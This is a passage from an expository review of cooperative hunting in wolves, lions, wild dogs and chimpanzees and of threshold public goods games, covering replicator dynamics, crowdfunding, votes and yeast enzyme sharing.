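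For example, a pack of ten wolves that kills an animal with 200 kg of meat gets 20 kg per wolf. If a wolf gives up the equivalent of 1 kg to join the hunt, it gains only if it raises the chance of a kill by more than 5 percentage points. In a pack of twenty, each share is 10 kg, so the wolf has to raise the chance by more than 10 points.

N is the number of animals that eat, not the number that hunt, and it can include other species. *Effect of Sociality and Season on Gray Wolf Foraging Behavior* reports that bears scavenged about half of the large carcasses researchers examined in Yellowstone National Park in June and July. *Wolf Pack Size and Food Acquisition* cites a study in which members of packs of six to twelve each got only 35–60% as much food as a wolf living in a pair.

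A group can strengthen the incentive to hunt by giving meat only to hunters, but this can attract too many hunters. Suppose four hunters have a 40% chance of killing the same 200 kg animal, so each expects 20 kg. A fifth hunter who added nothing to the chance of a kill would still expect 16 kg, all of it taken from the other four.

Hunting can also stop when the hunter's share disappears. Boesch (2002) describes a troop of baboons at Gilgil in Kenya whose dominant male led regular hunts, while the others who joined in were content with scraps. After he lost his rank, his successor stole everything he caught. The former leader stopped hunting, the others stopped too, and hunting soon disappeared from the troop.

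### When holding back pays

*The Evolution of Cooperative Hunting* (Packer and Ruttan, 1988) uses game theory to model when a predator should hunt with its companions and when it should leave the hunting to them. Predators that follow the strategy Packer and Ruttan called cheating wait for a companion to attack and then eat from the kill. If nobody attacks, one of the cheaters hunts alone. A group of cheaters therefore succeeds no more often than a single hunter, while a group of cooperators succeeds more often as it grows. The data that Packer and Ruttan collected from field studies fell between these two predictions.

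They found that animals should cooperate more when a lone hunter rarely succeeds. To see why, suppose each hunter has the same independent chance of making the kill. The table shows how many percentage points each successive hunter adds to the group's chance. It also shows how many hunters gain by joining in the two packs above, where a hunter must add more than 5 and more than 10 points, respectively, to gain.

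| Lone hunter's chance | 1st hunter adds | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Hunters in a pack of ten | Hunters in a pack of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 4 | 3 |
| 12% | 12 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 7 | 2 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With easy prey, a few hunters make a kill so likely that another adds little. With harder prey, another hunter can improve the odds more, so more of the pack should hunt. But in a larger pack, each wolf's share may be too small to justify the effort.

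Nobody in either pack should attempt the hardest prey if the hunters' separate chances of success simply add up. Hunting it is worthwhile only if the hunters make one another more effective, for example by cutting off its escape. Later hunters can then add more than earlier ones, and the production function starts to resemble a step.

The size and number of prey also affect the incentive to join a hunt. A larger carcass increases each share, but large prey is often more dangerous. Packer and Ruttan found that cooperation did not benefit lions that caught only one animal per hunt. When a group can kill several animals from a herd, an extra hunter can add meat even after the first kill is nearly certain.

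### Wolves hunting elk and bison

The most detailed test comes from Yellowstone, where MacNulty, Smith and colleagues (2012, *Nonlinear effects of group size on the success of wolves hunting elk*) observed 469 encounters between wolves and elk and could recognise 94 of the wolves individually. They divided each hunt into attacking, singling out one elk and killing it. Success at each stage rose with the number of wolves taking part, up to three or four, and then levelled off.

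Individual wolves held back in larger groups. This effect was strongest at the killing stage, when an elk is most likely to injure a wolf by kicking or trampling it. Breeding wolves, which usually had pups to feed, held back less. When attacking and singling out an elk, wolves also held back more if their companions were good hunters.

MacNulty and colleagues considered other explanations. If wolves were getting in one another's way, larger groups should have taken longer to complete each stage, but they did not. Poor hunters in the group did not explain the levelling off. Wolves were not taking turns either, since those that had performed a task earlier in the day were more likely to perform it again. The evidence is weaker for killing than for attacking, because a model in which group size had no effect on killing fitted the data almost as well as the best model, which had a bend at four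 wolves.

Because some wolves held back, the observed curve is not exactly a production function. It reflects how many wolves took part at each stage, not how hard they tried. Eight wolves that all tried their hardest might do better than four, even though groups of eight did no better in practice.

*Influence of Group Size on the Success of Wolves Hunting Bison* (MacNulty, Tallian and colleagues, 2014) applied the same methods to 239 encounters with bison, which are larger and more aggressive than elk. The chance of capturing a bison rose with the number of wolves attacking, up to about 11 (plausible range 9 to 13). A lone wolf captured a bison in about 1% of attempts, compared with 14% for elk.

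Below the bend, each extra wolf multiplied the odds of a capture (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.4 for both kinds of prey. Starting from the solo rates, this gives approximately the following chances:

| Wolves attacking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elk captured | 14% | 19% | 25% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Bison captured | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 17% | 23% |

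Neither curve is a step. The largest single increment for bison is about 5 points, less than a quarter of the total, and even 11 wolves usually fail. But the two curves give a self-interested wolf very different incentives. Suppose each wolf's share of a kill would be 25 kg and a wolf loses the equivalent of 1 kg by joining. It then gains by joining if that raises the chance of success by more than 4 points.

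With elk, the first four wolves add about 14, 5, 6 and 7 points, so each of them gains by hunting. A fifth would add nothing, so the only equilibrium has four hunters. With bison, the second wolf adds less than half a point, and no wolf adds more than 4 until the tenth joins. There are two equilibria, one with 11 wolves attacking and one with none. A wolf facing a bison is therefore in much the same position as Rousseau's hunters, even though the production function is smooth. If the cost were lower or the share larger, fewer wolves would have to attack before another gained by joining.

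The bison estimates are uncertain. The capture data cover only 106 encounters, and a model with no bend fitted almost as well, so success may keep rising beyond 13 wolves. Capture meant biting and holding a bison, and captured bison often escaped, so a kill probably needs more wolves than a capture. MacNulty and colleagues also did not measure how much each wolf did in these hunts. They inferred greater cooperation from the continued rise in success in larger groups.

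Wolves do not always live in packs of the best size for hunting bison. The pack that hunted bison in Yellowstone's Pelican Valley averaged 10.6 wolves, close to the estimated bend. But in Canada's Wood Buffalo National Park, where wolves hunt mainly bison, packs averaged only 8.6.

### Lions: when every hunter has a role

Lions are the clearest example of how hunters can make one another more effective. *Cooperative hunting in lions* (Stander, 1992) describes 486 coordinated hunts on the open plains of Etosha National Park in Namibia. Some lionesses, called wings, circled the prey while others, called centres, lay in wait. Wings stalked about 320 metres on average and centres about 30. When the prey ran from the wings, the centres often caught it. Lionesses made 73% of their catches of large or fast prey from an ambush.

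Lone lionesses caught such prey in 2.3% of hunts. Groups in which every lioness stalked straight toward the prey succeeded 14% of the time, and coordinated groups 27%. In one pride, hunts succeeded 17% of the time when more than half of the lionesses were in their usual roles, compared with 7% otherwise. Success therefore depended on the hunters' positions as well as their number, and a simple threshold leaves out their positions.

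Lions' hunting success in Etosha shows no sign of a single jump. It rose as groups grew from one lion to seven, for each of the five main prey species, according to earlier research cited in *Prey depletion and the effect of group size on cooperative hunting* (Creel, Goodheart and colleagues, 2026), a field study of African wild dogs. The lions thus had no obvious group size beyond which to hold back, and Stander reports that every lioness present took part in every coordinated hunt. This is partly true by definition, because Stander counted a hunt as coordinated only if all the lionesses were alert and watching the prey.

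Lions in Tanzania's Serengeti held back more often than those in Etosha. Scheel and Packer (1991), in *Group hunting behaviour of lions*, found that Serengeti lions were more likely to stay out of a group hunt for warthog, which is relatively easy to catch, than one for zebra or buffalo. They concluded that these lions were exploiting their companions. The difference between the two places fits Packer and Ruttan's prediction, since lone lions in parts of East Africa succeed in 11–29% of hunts, many times the rate in Etosha. But biologists can mistake a specialised hunter for a free rider. A lion in the centre position that creeps forward 30 metres looks idle until it catches the prey, whereas the Serengeti lions that held back also stayed out of the final stages of the hunt.

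In one large data set from the Serengeti, groups of lions made a kill in 30% of hunts and lone lions in 15%. At those rates, if the prey were the same size, each lion in a pair would get as much meat per hunt as a lone lion, but each lion in a group of four would get half as much. Packer and colleagues argued in 1990 that food does not explain why female lions live in groups, and pointed instead to the defence of cubs and territory. Boesch (2006) notes that in some populations of lions and cheetahs, individuals would often do better to hunt alone.

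### Wild dogs: when larger packs change their prey

For African wild dogs, the size of the prize can depend on the number of hunters. *Communal hunting and pack size in African wild dogs, Lycaon-pictus* (Creel and Creel, 1995) analysed 905 hunts and 404 kills by packs of 3 to 20 adults in the Selous Game Reserve in Tanzania. Larger packs succeeded more often, ran shorter distances, killed larger prey and were more likely to kill several animals at once. Packs of fewer than nine adults mostly killed impala, which averaged 32 kg, while larger packs mostly killed wildebeest, which averaged 93 kg.

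The largest packs killed prey that was, on average, three times the size of the smallest packs' prey, but they had almost seven times as many adults. Each kill therefore provided less than half as much prey per dog. Creel and colleagues report that larger packs more than made up the difference in other ways, and that each dog's net energy gain rose with pack size.

In *Achilles' heel of sociality revealed by energetic poverty trap in cursorial hunters*, Rasmussen, Gusset and colleagues instead estimated from data on 22 packs that each dog's net energy intake rises quickly up to a pack size of five, peaks at ten and then declines. Success against hard-to-catch wildebeest also rises gradually, levelling off at 12–14 dogs. MacNulty and colleagues point out that this is close to the pack size at which success levels off for wolves hunting bison.

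The benefits of a large pack also depend on which prey is available. Creel and colleagues studied wild dogs in two parts of Zambia where poachers have killed much of the game, especially larger species. In 346 kills, prey size did not increase with pack size. Large antelopes made up only about 2% of the kills by packs of nine or more adults, whereas wildebeest had made up 47% of the kills by packs of that size in Selous. Motion sensors on dogs from 13 packs showed that dogs in larger packs moved farther and worked harder, after allowing for the density of prey and lions.

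Creel and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the loss of large prey, but some of the contrast with Selous has another cause, since wildebeest have never been common in one of the two Zambian areas. A pack that was one standard deviation larger also moved only about 0.05 standard deviations farther per minute. Still, these dogs show no sign of the simplest kind of free riding, in which members of larger packs do less. The sensors recorded all of a dog's activity, though, so they cannot show whether it held back when the pack attacked.

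### Chimpanzees and whale hunters

Chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast hunt monkeys in groups. According to Creel and colleagues, the mass of prey rises eightfold as the number of hunters goes from one to seven in data that Christophe Boesch published in 1994. If the rise is steady, it is nearly linear, and the meat per hunter barely changes. Boesch argued that cooperation lasts at Taï because lone hunters rarely succeed and because hunters get more meat than bystanders. This sharing gives a chimpanzee a reason to keep hunting even if its help adds little to the chance of a kill.

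Chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania hunt less cooperatively, and lone hunters do much better there. Curt Busse studied them in the 1970s and published his findings in a 1978 letter, which he reprinted with a new introduction in *Do Chimpanzees Hunt Cooperatively?* (2026). His observations, including that hunters often fled with their catch, challenged the idea that hunting monkeys depends on collective action. The same species hunting similar prey can thus face different production functions in different places.

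The hunt that looks most like a true step is whaling in the Indonesian village of Lamalera, where men hunt from boats. *Kinship, lineage identity, and an evolutionary perspective* (Alvard, 2002) records crews of 8 to 14 men across all 853 hunts between May and August 1999. A boat needs enough people to row, steer and harpoon, so the first few men add nothing unless others join them. But these data cannot show whether success levels off with more men, or how sharply it would fall with fewer, because no crew smaller than eight went out.

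In *Rousseau's Whale Hunt?* (2002), Michael Alvard and David Nolin argued that the whale hunt is a coordination game, because men do better by whaling together than by fishing alone. The village also limits free riding by deciding who gets the meat. In *Carcass ownership and meat distribution by big-game cooperative hunters* (2002), Alvard found that the right to a share depends mainly on taking part as a hunter, a craftsman or a member of the group that owns the boat.

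### Which hunts come close to a step?

Some animal hunts come close to a step because a lone hunter often cannot overcome the prey's defence. Creel and colleagues cite a study of spotted hyenas hunting wildebeest calves in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater, in which lone hyenas succeeded 15% of the time and groups 74%. A mother wildebeest can often drive off one hyena, but a second can seize the calf while she is busy. Similarly, prides with fewer than five hunting lions rarely kill buffalo, which are common prey for larger prides.

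Collective hunting fits the step-level model poorly when one or two hunters can often catch the prey. Wolves hunting elk face something closer to a volunteer's dilemma, since one hunter provides a large part of the benefit and each additional hunter is more tempted to hold back. In most studies of carnivores, hunting success levels off at two to five hunters. Few of these studies included groups of more than six hunting difficult prey, so they may overstate how quickly returns usually diminish.

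A smooth average can also hide steps in individual hunts. Suppose two wolves can always kill a weak elk, while killing a strong elk always takes six. Each elk is then a step-level good, but success averaged over many elk of differing strength rises gradually with the number of wolves. A wolf that can judge an elk's strength faces a step at two or six, but one that cannot faces the average curve, as players do when they are unsure of the threshold. None of these field studies measured what a predator knows about its prey when it decides whether to join.

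Defending a carcass may take more animals than killing the prey. Boza and Számadó note that small groups of lions have trouble defending their kills against hyenas. In *Confrontational scavenging as a possible source for language and cooperation*, Bickerton and Szathmáry (2011) suggest that human ancestors faced a similar threshold about two million years ago, when they needed most of a band to drive rival scavengers from a dead elephant while others butchered it. This scenario rests on indirect evidence, such as the order of cut marks and tooth marks on bones, and nobody can measure how many people were needed.

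The step model is therefore most accurate for a whaling crew. For predators hunting bison, buffalo or other dangerous prey, it exaggerates how sharply the chance of success rises as more hunters join, but it can correctly predict that no animal will attack unless enough others do. For elk, warthog and other prey that a lone hunter has a fair chance of catching, it is wrong about both how returns change with group size and the incentive to join.

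## How does cooperation evolve when returns are stepped?

If wolves that join a hunt leave more offspring than wolves that hold back, joining becomes more common over the generations, without any wolf having to work out whether it is worthwhile. Habits can spread similarly among people who copy whoever does better. Evolutionary game theorists model both processes with replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than its alternative and declines when it earns less.

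The simplest version assumes a very large population whose members meet in random groups, and in which each member either always contributes or never does. If a share p of the population contributes, that share changes at the rate:

p(1 − p) × average gain from contributing

The average gain from contributing is what contributors earn minus what free riders earn, averaged over all the groups they might land in. The share of contributors stops changing when this gain is zero, or when everyone contributes or everyone free rides.

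### The average gain in the five-person example

On the line, the average gain is −4 at every value of p, so contributing dies out.

For a single step at three contributors, the average gain from contributing is 30 × 6p²(1 − p)² − 10, which is zero at the two mixed equilibria, 38% and 62%. When half the population contributes, contributors earn 1.25 tokens more than free riders, so they spread. When 70% contribute, too many contributions are surplus and free riders earn 2.1 tokens more, so the share of contributors falls. The population therefore settles at 62%, which is stable, while 38% is a tipping point. Just below 38%, contributors earn slightly less than free riders, so their share falls, more groups miss the threshold, and the decline continues until nobody contributes.

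Within any group that contains both types, a free rider earns 10 tokens more than a contributor. Contributors can still do better on average, because each one adds a contributor to their own group. When half the population contributes, a contributor's group reaches the threshold 69% of the time, so the contributor earns 20.6 tokens on average. A free rider's group reaches it 31% of the time, so the free rider averages 19.4, including the 10 tokens they kept. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* describes such cases as instances of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds inside every group reverses when the groups are pooled.

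The steep S, with increments of 3, 4, 16, 4 and 3, has the same equilibria as the single step when players know what the others will do, but its average gain from contributing is negative at every value of p. The gain is highest, at about −1.6, when half the population contributes. A player gains 6 tokens by contributing when exactly two others in the group contribute, which happens at most 37.5% of the time, and loses 6 or 7 tokens otherwise. Three contributors who stayed together could keep providing the good, but random grouping keeps splitting them up.

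It is therefore much easier to get a cooperative equilibrium than a population that keeps contributing. In *Optimal strategies and cost-benefit analysis of the n-player weightlifting game*, Cuaresma, Chiba and colleagues (2022) studied players who each decide whether to help lift a weight, when more lifters make success more likely. With four players, the gain from each additional lifter can be above or below the cost of lifting, which gives 16 patterns. In 15 of them, an equilibrium with at least one contributor exists, because a single gain above the cost is enough. When groups form at random, a stable mix of contributors and non-contributors requires larger gains. If the five-person example has a symmetrical S-shaped curve, the third contribution must add more than 20 of the 30 tokens for any stable mix to exist, although 10 is enough to create the equilibrium.

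### Counting sign changes

In larger groups, the average gain is a high-degree polynomial that is hard to solve. Peña and colleagues showed that much of the answer can be found from the gains from switching, listed in order of the number of other contributors. The number of mixes at which the average gain is zero either equals the number of sign changes in this list or is smaller by an even number. Contributors can spread when rare only if the first nonzero gain is positive, and full contribution is stable only if the last nonzero gain is positive.

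| Shape | Gains with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 other contributors | Sign changes | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | −4, −4, −4, −4, −4 | 0 | Contributing dies out |
| Decelerating | +2, −2, −5, −7, −8 | 1 | Stable mix at 13% |
| Accelerating | −8, −7, −5, −2, +2 | 1 | Everyone contributes if the share starts above 87%, otherwise nobody |
| One step at three | −10, −10, +20, −10, −10 | 2 | Stable mix at 62% if the share starts above 38%, otherwise nobody |
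| Steep S | −7, −6, +6, −6, −7 | 2 | Contributing dies out |
| Two steps | −10, +5, −10, +5, −10 | 4 | Contributing dies out |

If the gains change sign once, there is exactly one mix. It is stable if they go from positive to negative and a tipping point if they go from negative to positive. If the gains change sign twice, as for the single step and the steep S, the number of mixes also depends on whether the average gain ever rises above zero.

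The game has equilibria with two and four contributors, one at each step, but contributing still dies out because a player's contribution completes a step too rarely to cover its cost of 10 tokens. If contributing cost 7 tokens, the population could settle at 75% contributors. There would be only one stable mix, rather than one for each step, because random groups vary so much in composition that the effects of the two steps merge.

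*Frequency-dependent returns* studies goods whose multiplication factor changes steadily with the number of contributors. If the factor in the five-person example falls from 6 for a lone contributor to 3 when all five contribute, the increments are 12, 9, 6, 3 and 0, and the population settles at 17% contributors. If the factor instead rises from 0.5 to 3, the increments are 1, 3.5, 6, 8.5 and 11, and contributing spreads only if more than 90% of the population contributes at the start. A steadily changing factor can produce either a stable mix or a tipping point, but only S-shaped or stepped returns can produce both.

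### Why cooperation can collapse suddenly

Bach, Helvik and Christiansen (2006), in *The evolution of n-player cooperation*, analysed a threshold game small enough to solve exactly, with groups of three in which two must contribute. If the good is worth b to each member and contributing costs c, the average gain is zero at:

p = ½ ± ½√(1 − 2c/b)

With a benefit of 30 and a cost of 10, the tipping point is at 21% contributors and the stable mix is at 79%. As the cost rises, the two points move closer together, and at a cost of 15 they meet at 50% and disappear. The share of contributors therefore declines slowly from 79% to a little over half, then drops to zero.

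Lowering the cost back to 10 does not undo the collapse, because a population of free riders has fewer cooperators than the 21% tipping point. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, call this hysteresis, the term for an effect that outlasts its cause.

In many real projects, contributions beyond the minimum still help. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009) modelled a good that pays nothing below a threshold and pays according to the linear formula once the threshold is met. If the five players face a linear good with an MPCR of 0.8 and no threshold, contributing dies out. If the good pays nothing unless at least three people contribute, a population that starts above 41% contributors settles at 82%. The threshold never makes the good worth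 more, but it raises what the third contributor gets back from 8 tokens to 24. Similarly, in the 1989 experiment by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker, contributions initially rose when a linear good paid nothing below a threshold.

Even with a threshold, contributing dies out if the good's returns are too low. At the example's MPCR of 0.6, it dies out even though the third contributor gets back 18 tokens. A stable mix exists only if the MPCR is above about 0.66.

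### How much does steepness matter?

Archetti and Scheuring's *Coexistence of cooperation and defection in public goods games* (2011) showed that contributors and free riders can coexist even if players are unrelated and never meet again. Its production function is an S-shaped curve with an adjustable midpoint and steepness. The curve becomes a single step at very high steepness and a line at very low steepness.

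In their review, Archetti and Scheuring report that changing the steepness moves the stable mix only slightly unless the curve is nearly straight. They conclude that a threshold game is a good approximation to many social dilemmas, and that the linear game is a special case. The five-person example supports this only when the cost of contributing is low. At a cost of 7 tokens, the population would settle at 73% contributors with the single step and 69% with the steep S, while contributing would die out with the line. At a cost of 10, the population would still settle at 62% contributors with the step, but contributing would die out with the steep S.

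This is because the highest cost at which cooperation can be sustained depends on the shape of the returns. It is 11.25 tokens for the single step, about 8.4 for the steep S-shaped curve and 7 for the gentle one. With linear returns, everyone contributes if the cost is below 6 tokens and nobody does if it is above 6. A step is therefore a good approximation of an S-shaped curve when the cost is well below the level at which cooperation on the curve would collapse.

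In simulations by Boza and Számadó, cooperation collapsed at the same cost for a strict step and for a wide range of steep curves. The exception was a good that required every group member to contribute, where a small change in steepness could make a large difference. In that case, even a modest chance of succeeding with one contributor missing gives each member a strong reason to free ride.

### Can a higher threshold help?

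De Jaegher showed that cooperation can become more likely when a good needs more contributors, because a higher threshold can raise a player's chance of being decisive. When the good needs k of n players, this chance is highest if a share (k − 1)/(n − 1) of the population contributes. In groups of five, the highest possible chance is 100% for a threshold of one, 42% for two, 37.5% for three, 42% for four and 100% for five. It is higher for four than for three because exactly three of the other four players are more likely to contribute when most of the population does than exactly two are when half does.

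Suppose the good is worth 25 tokens to each member instead of 30, and contributing still costs 10. Contributing is then worthwhile only if a player's contribution is decisive at least 40% of the time.

| Contributors needed, out of five | Share of contributors must start above | Stable share of contributors | Groups that get the good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 68% |
| 2 | 18% | 32% | 52% |
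| 3 | – | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 68% | 82% | 77% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Increasing the threshold from three to four raises the success rate from zero to 77%. De Jaegher connects this result to the common-enemy hypothesis, which holds that harsh conditions encourage animals to cooperate and goes back at least to the naturalist Peter Kropotkin. Larger prey, for instance, might require more hunters, making each hunter more likely to be needed.

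The result holds only when the cost is high relative to the benefit. With five players, the cost must be between 37.5% and 42% of the benefit for thresholds of two and four to sustain contributing while a threshold of three does not. Above 42%, only thresholds of one and five can sustain it. Below 37.5%, every threshold can sustain some contributing, and De Jaegher found that whether a higher one helps depends on how one measures cooperation. The comparison also holds the cost and benefit fixed, but larger prey may be more dangerous and provide more meat.

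The population must also already contain many contributors. If every starting share were equally likely, a good that needed four contributors would attract enough of them about a third of the time, so groups would end up getting it only 25% of the time, compared with 43% for a good that needed two. A higher threshold therefore improves on a middling one but, by this measure, not on a low one.

De Jaegher concludes that the effect is strongest in small groups. With 20 players and the same payoffs, a good that needed all of them to contribute would require a starting share of more than 95%.

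### Do fixed costs drive these results?

The models so far mostly assume that each contributor pays the same amount whatever happens. Peña and colleagues proved that the gains from contributing still change sign twice for any positive costs, as long as the good needs more than one contributor but not all of them, and the decisive contributor still gains. Suppose that, in the five-person example with a step at three, contributors pay 10 tokens each if three or fewer contribute, but split a total cost of 30 if four or five do. The tipping point then moves from 38% to 36%, and the stable mix from 62% to 70%.

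Whether people pay when the group fails matters more. With a money-back guarantee, the gains are 0, 0, +20, −10 and −10, so they change sign only once and the tipping point disappears. Contributors spread from any starting share until they make up two thirds of the population. Under the "no greed" rule, where everyone pays if the group succeeds, the gains are −10, −10, +20, 0 and 0. There is then a tipping point at one third, above which everyone ends up contributing.

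### Do random groups drive them?

The assumption of random groups in a very large population matters more. In a small population, helping one's group also means helping a large fraction of one's competitors. Pacheco and colleagues give the example of a linear game with groups of ten and an MPCR of 1.2, where contributing directly benefits the contributor. Contributors still do worse than free riders if the population has fewer than 55 members. In the five-person step game, free riders earn more than contributors at every mix of the two if the population has fewer than 20 members. With exactly 20, contributors earn more only when half the population contributes, and then by just 0.03 tokens.

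Mikkelsen and Bach (2016), in *Threshold Games and Cooperation on Multiplayer Graphs*, found that most kinds of population structure, in which individuals interact mainly with their neighbours, reduced cooperation in threshold games. Players behaved as if they belonged to a much smaller, fully mixed population. This is surprising because biologists often say that local interaction helps cooperation by allowing contributors to benefit one another.

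Network structure does help contributions spread in other models. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied players on a network who could contribute any amount up to a maximum. With linear returns, contributions evolved to the maximum or to zero. In groups of five, contributions spread only if the MPCR exceeded 5/7, or about 0.71, whereas it would have to exceed 1 in a large, fully mixed population. The MPCR of 0.6 in the five-person example is too low in either case.

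The shape of returns affected contributions on the network similarly to how it does in random groups. With diminishing returns, contributions could settle at an intermediate level. With an S-shaped curve, a low threshold produced one stable level of contributions and a high threshold produced only a tipping point, while an intermediate threshold could produce both. Archetti (2014), in *Stable Heterogeneity for the Production of Diffusible Factors in Cell Populations*, likewise found in a model of cells on a grid that producers and non-producers could coexist with S-shaped benefits but never with linear ones.

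Chen, Szolnoki and colleagues varied the steepness of the benefit curve in *Impact of generalized benefit functions on the evolution of cooperation* (2012). They simulated 10,000 players on a square grid, each belonging to five overlapping groups of five. Players could give any fraction of a full contribution and tended to copy neighbours who earned more. On a very shallow curve, everyone ended up giving nothing because the benefit hardly depended on what they gave. When the cost was not too high, contributions were largest at an intermediate steepness and threshold.

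On the steepest curves, players contributed less but could still get the good. In one simulation, a group needed contributions totalling about 2.5, and the players gave 0.1, 0.55 or 1 each. Those who gave 0.55 displaced the others. Five of them contribute 2.75 in total, just over the threshold. With higher costs, the steepness that produced the largest contributions rose and the threshold fell.

De Jaegher notes that earlier simulations of structured populations also found the most cooperation at intermediate thresholds, the opposite of the result for random groups, and suggests that contributors there benefit most from having other contributors nearby. The advantage of high thresholds is therefore specific to populations that are well mixed or nearly so.

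In Boza and Számadó's simulations, groups of five also fought one another for territory. When everyone had to fight, the sudden collapse of cooperation disappeared. Groups did best when their number of contributors was close to the threshold rather than as high as possible, so free riders persisted unless the good needed everyone to contribute. When fighting was optional and costly, the collapse returned in randomly mixed populations but not in spatial ones.

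## How common are steps in real social dilemmas?

Stepped and linear returns lead to very different behaviour, so it matters which kind real groups face, and writers disagree about this. Taylor and Ward, quoted by Hovi, argued that people can usually exploit lakes, rivers, fisheries and the atmosphere up to a critical level without much harm, but that beyond it "use value falls catastrophically". Several evolutionary theorists regard linear returns as the exception in nature. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* takes this view and quotes Archetti and Scheuring's statement that "no linear public goods have been reported" outside artificial experiments. *Why humans might help strangers*, a 2015 review, likewise rejects the assumption that every social dilemma is a many-player prisoner's dilemma.

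Abele and Stasser used similar examples to argue that steps are uncommon. Farmers who put too many cattle on a common pasture are likely to have underfed cattle and lower profits well before the grass disappears. Each gallon a town takes from a lake makes water harder and more expensive to supply. As air pollution increases, the quality of life declines. If fewer people pay their licence fees, a public broadcaster's programmes get worse, but no single refusal shuts it down. Abele and Stasser accepted that the complete destruction of the pasture could count as a threshold, but they thought people rarely face the problem in those terms.

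Both sides argued from examples and did not count cases. They also partly described different ranges of the same curve, since Taylor and Ward focused on what happens at the critical level and Abele and Stasser on what happens before it.

### Non-linear, steep or decisive?

The argument conflates the claims that returns are non-linear, that they are steep, and that one person's contribution can be decisive. Returns are non-linear if any two increments differ, which is easy to show. They are steep if a few increments provide most of the benefit. One person's contribution can be decisive only if that person has a realistic chance of producing one of those large increments.

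A good can meet one of these conditions without meeting the next. The gentle S-shaped curve in the five-person example is non-linear, but no increment covers the cost of contributing, so a self-interested player behaves as they would in the linear game. A national election has the steepest returns possible, but a voter has almost no chance of deciding the result. Conversely, wolves hunting bison face a smooth curve, but it is steep enough for each wolf to wait for the others.

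The theorists' claim is mainly about non-linearity, and even there it is a little too strong, because some real goods are linear. Waiters who pool their tips share a linear good, as does any group that splits its earnings equally. Pereda and colleagues give the example of a hospital that needs 50 litres of blood for 50 victims of an attack. Each litre can save a life until the hospital has 50, and further litres add nothing, so returns are linear over the whole range in which donations are useful.

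### Steps that people make by rule

Steps are easiest to find where a rule sets them. Kas and colleagues describe residents who need a majority vote to put solar panels on a shared roof. A few spend time gathering information and persuading neighbours, and they lose that time if the vote fails.

Even when a rule creates a sharp step, each person may be unlikely to be decisive. In a committee of five, if each of the other four members is equally likely to vote either way, a member decides the result 37.5% of the time. In 2003 the economists Casey Mulligan and Charles Hunter measured how often single votes are decisive in American elections. About one in 89,000 votes in congressional elections went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. In elections to state legislatures, which are smaller, it was about one in 15,000. If a voter's chance of being decisive were one in 89,000, and voting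 cost $10 worth of time, the voter would have to gain $890,000 from the result for voting to be worthwhile. Recounts and legal disputes also make the step less sharp when the result is very close.

Quorums are steps too, but Taylor and Ward's committee and Myatt and Wallace's are both hypothetical. These examples illustrate the shape of the returns but not how often one absent member prevents a decision.

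Crowdfunding provides better evidence about whether groups reach a step. Kickstarter, a website where people raise money for creative projects, collects pledges only if they reach a goal set by the organiser. In 2014 Ethan Mollick analysed about 48,500 of its projects and found that roughly 48% had reached their goals. Few projects ended just short. The unsuccessful ones raised about 10% of their goals on average, while half of the successful ones exceeded theirs by no more than about 10%.

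We would expect this from a game with one equilibrium near zero and another at the threshold, but there are other explanations. Weak projects may attract few pledges whatever the rule, and organisers who are slightly short can ask friends or relatives to make up the difference. Many backers also receive the finished product, so they are partly customers. The success rate falls within the 40% to 60% usual in laboratory games with refunds, but the payoffs are so different that the match may be a coincidence.

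Organisers can often choose whether to create a step. Some fundraising sites let them keep whatever they raise, which removes the step unless the project itself needs a minimum sum. An electricity company can promise to build a wind farm only if enough customers agree to pay extra, or it can buy a little more wind power for each customer who does. How common steps are therefore depends on organisers, who may choose a step because they expect it to raise more money.

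### Lumps in construction

A half-built bridge or lighthouse is useless. Hovi uses both as examples of lumpy goods but gives no figures for what each additional dollar would provide.

Design and financing choices can reduce the steps created by lumpy physical goods. A town that can't afford a four-lane bridge may be able to afford a two-lane bridge or a ferry. It can also borrow the full price, build the bridge immediately and repay the loan from later contributions. Each dollar contributed then reduces the debt by the same amount, so the return is roughly linear even though the bridge itself is still lumpy.

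Whether contributors face a step also depends on what happens to the money when a group falls short. In List and Lucking-Reiley's fundraising campaign, the research centre asked each group of households to pay for one computer, but a gift made without a refund helped the centre even if the group missed its target. An indivisible object produces a step for the contributor only if nobody can put a smaller sum to good use. Governments pay for most large bridges out of taxes, so residents don't decide individually whether to contribute.

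### Enzymes and growth factors

Some of the few directly measured production functions come from microbes. Yeast cells growing on sucrose release an enzyme, invertase, that splits it into simpler sugars outside the cell. Most of these sugars drift to neighbouring cells, including those that make no enzyme. In 2009 Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden grew mixtures of producers and non-producers and found that both types coexisted, because whichever was rarer grew faster. *Games microbes play*, a conference abstract on this work, attributes the coexistence to non-linear benefits and calls the interaction a snowdrift game, another name for two-player chicken.

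The measured curve was far from linear but had no step. Growth increased with roughly the 0.15 power of the glucose concentration, so a tenth of a given amount of glucose supports about 70% as much growth as the full amount, and half supports about 90%. The first producers therefore add a lot to growth, and later ones add very little. Each producer also captures about 1% of the sugar it releases before the rest drifts away, which gives it a further advantage when producers are rare.

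MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) studied the same enzyme in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* and showed that a yeast population can do best when some of its cells do not produce it. This could not happen in a linear social dilemma, because there the group always gains from another contributor.

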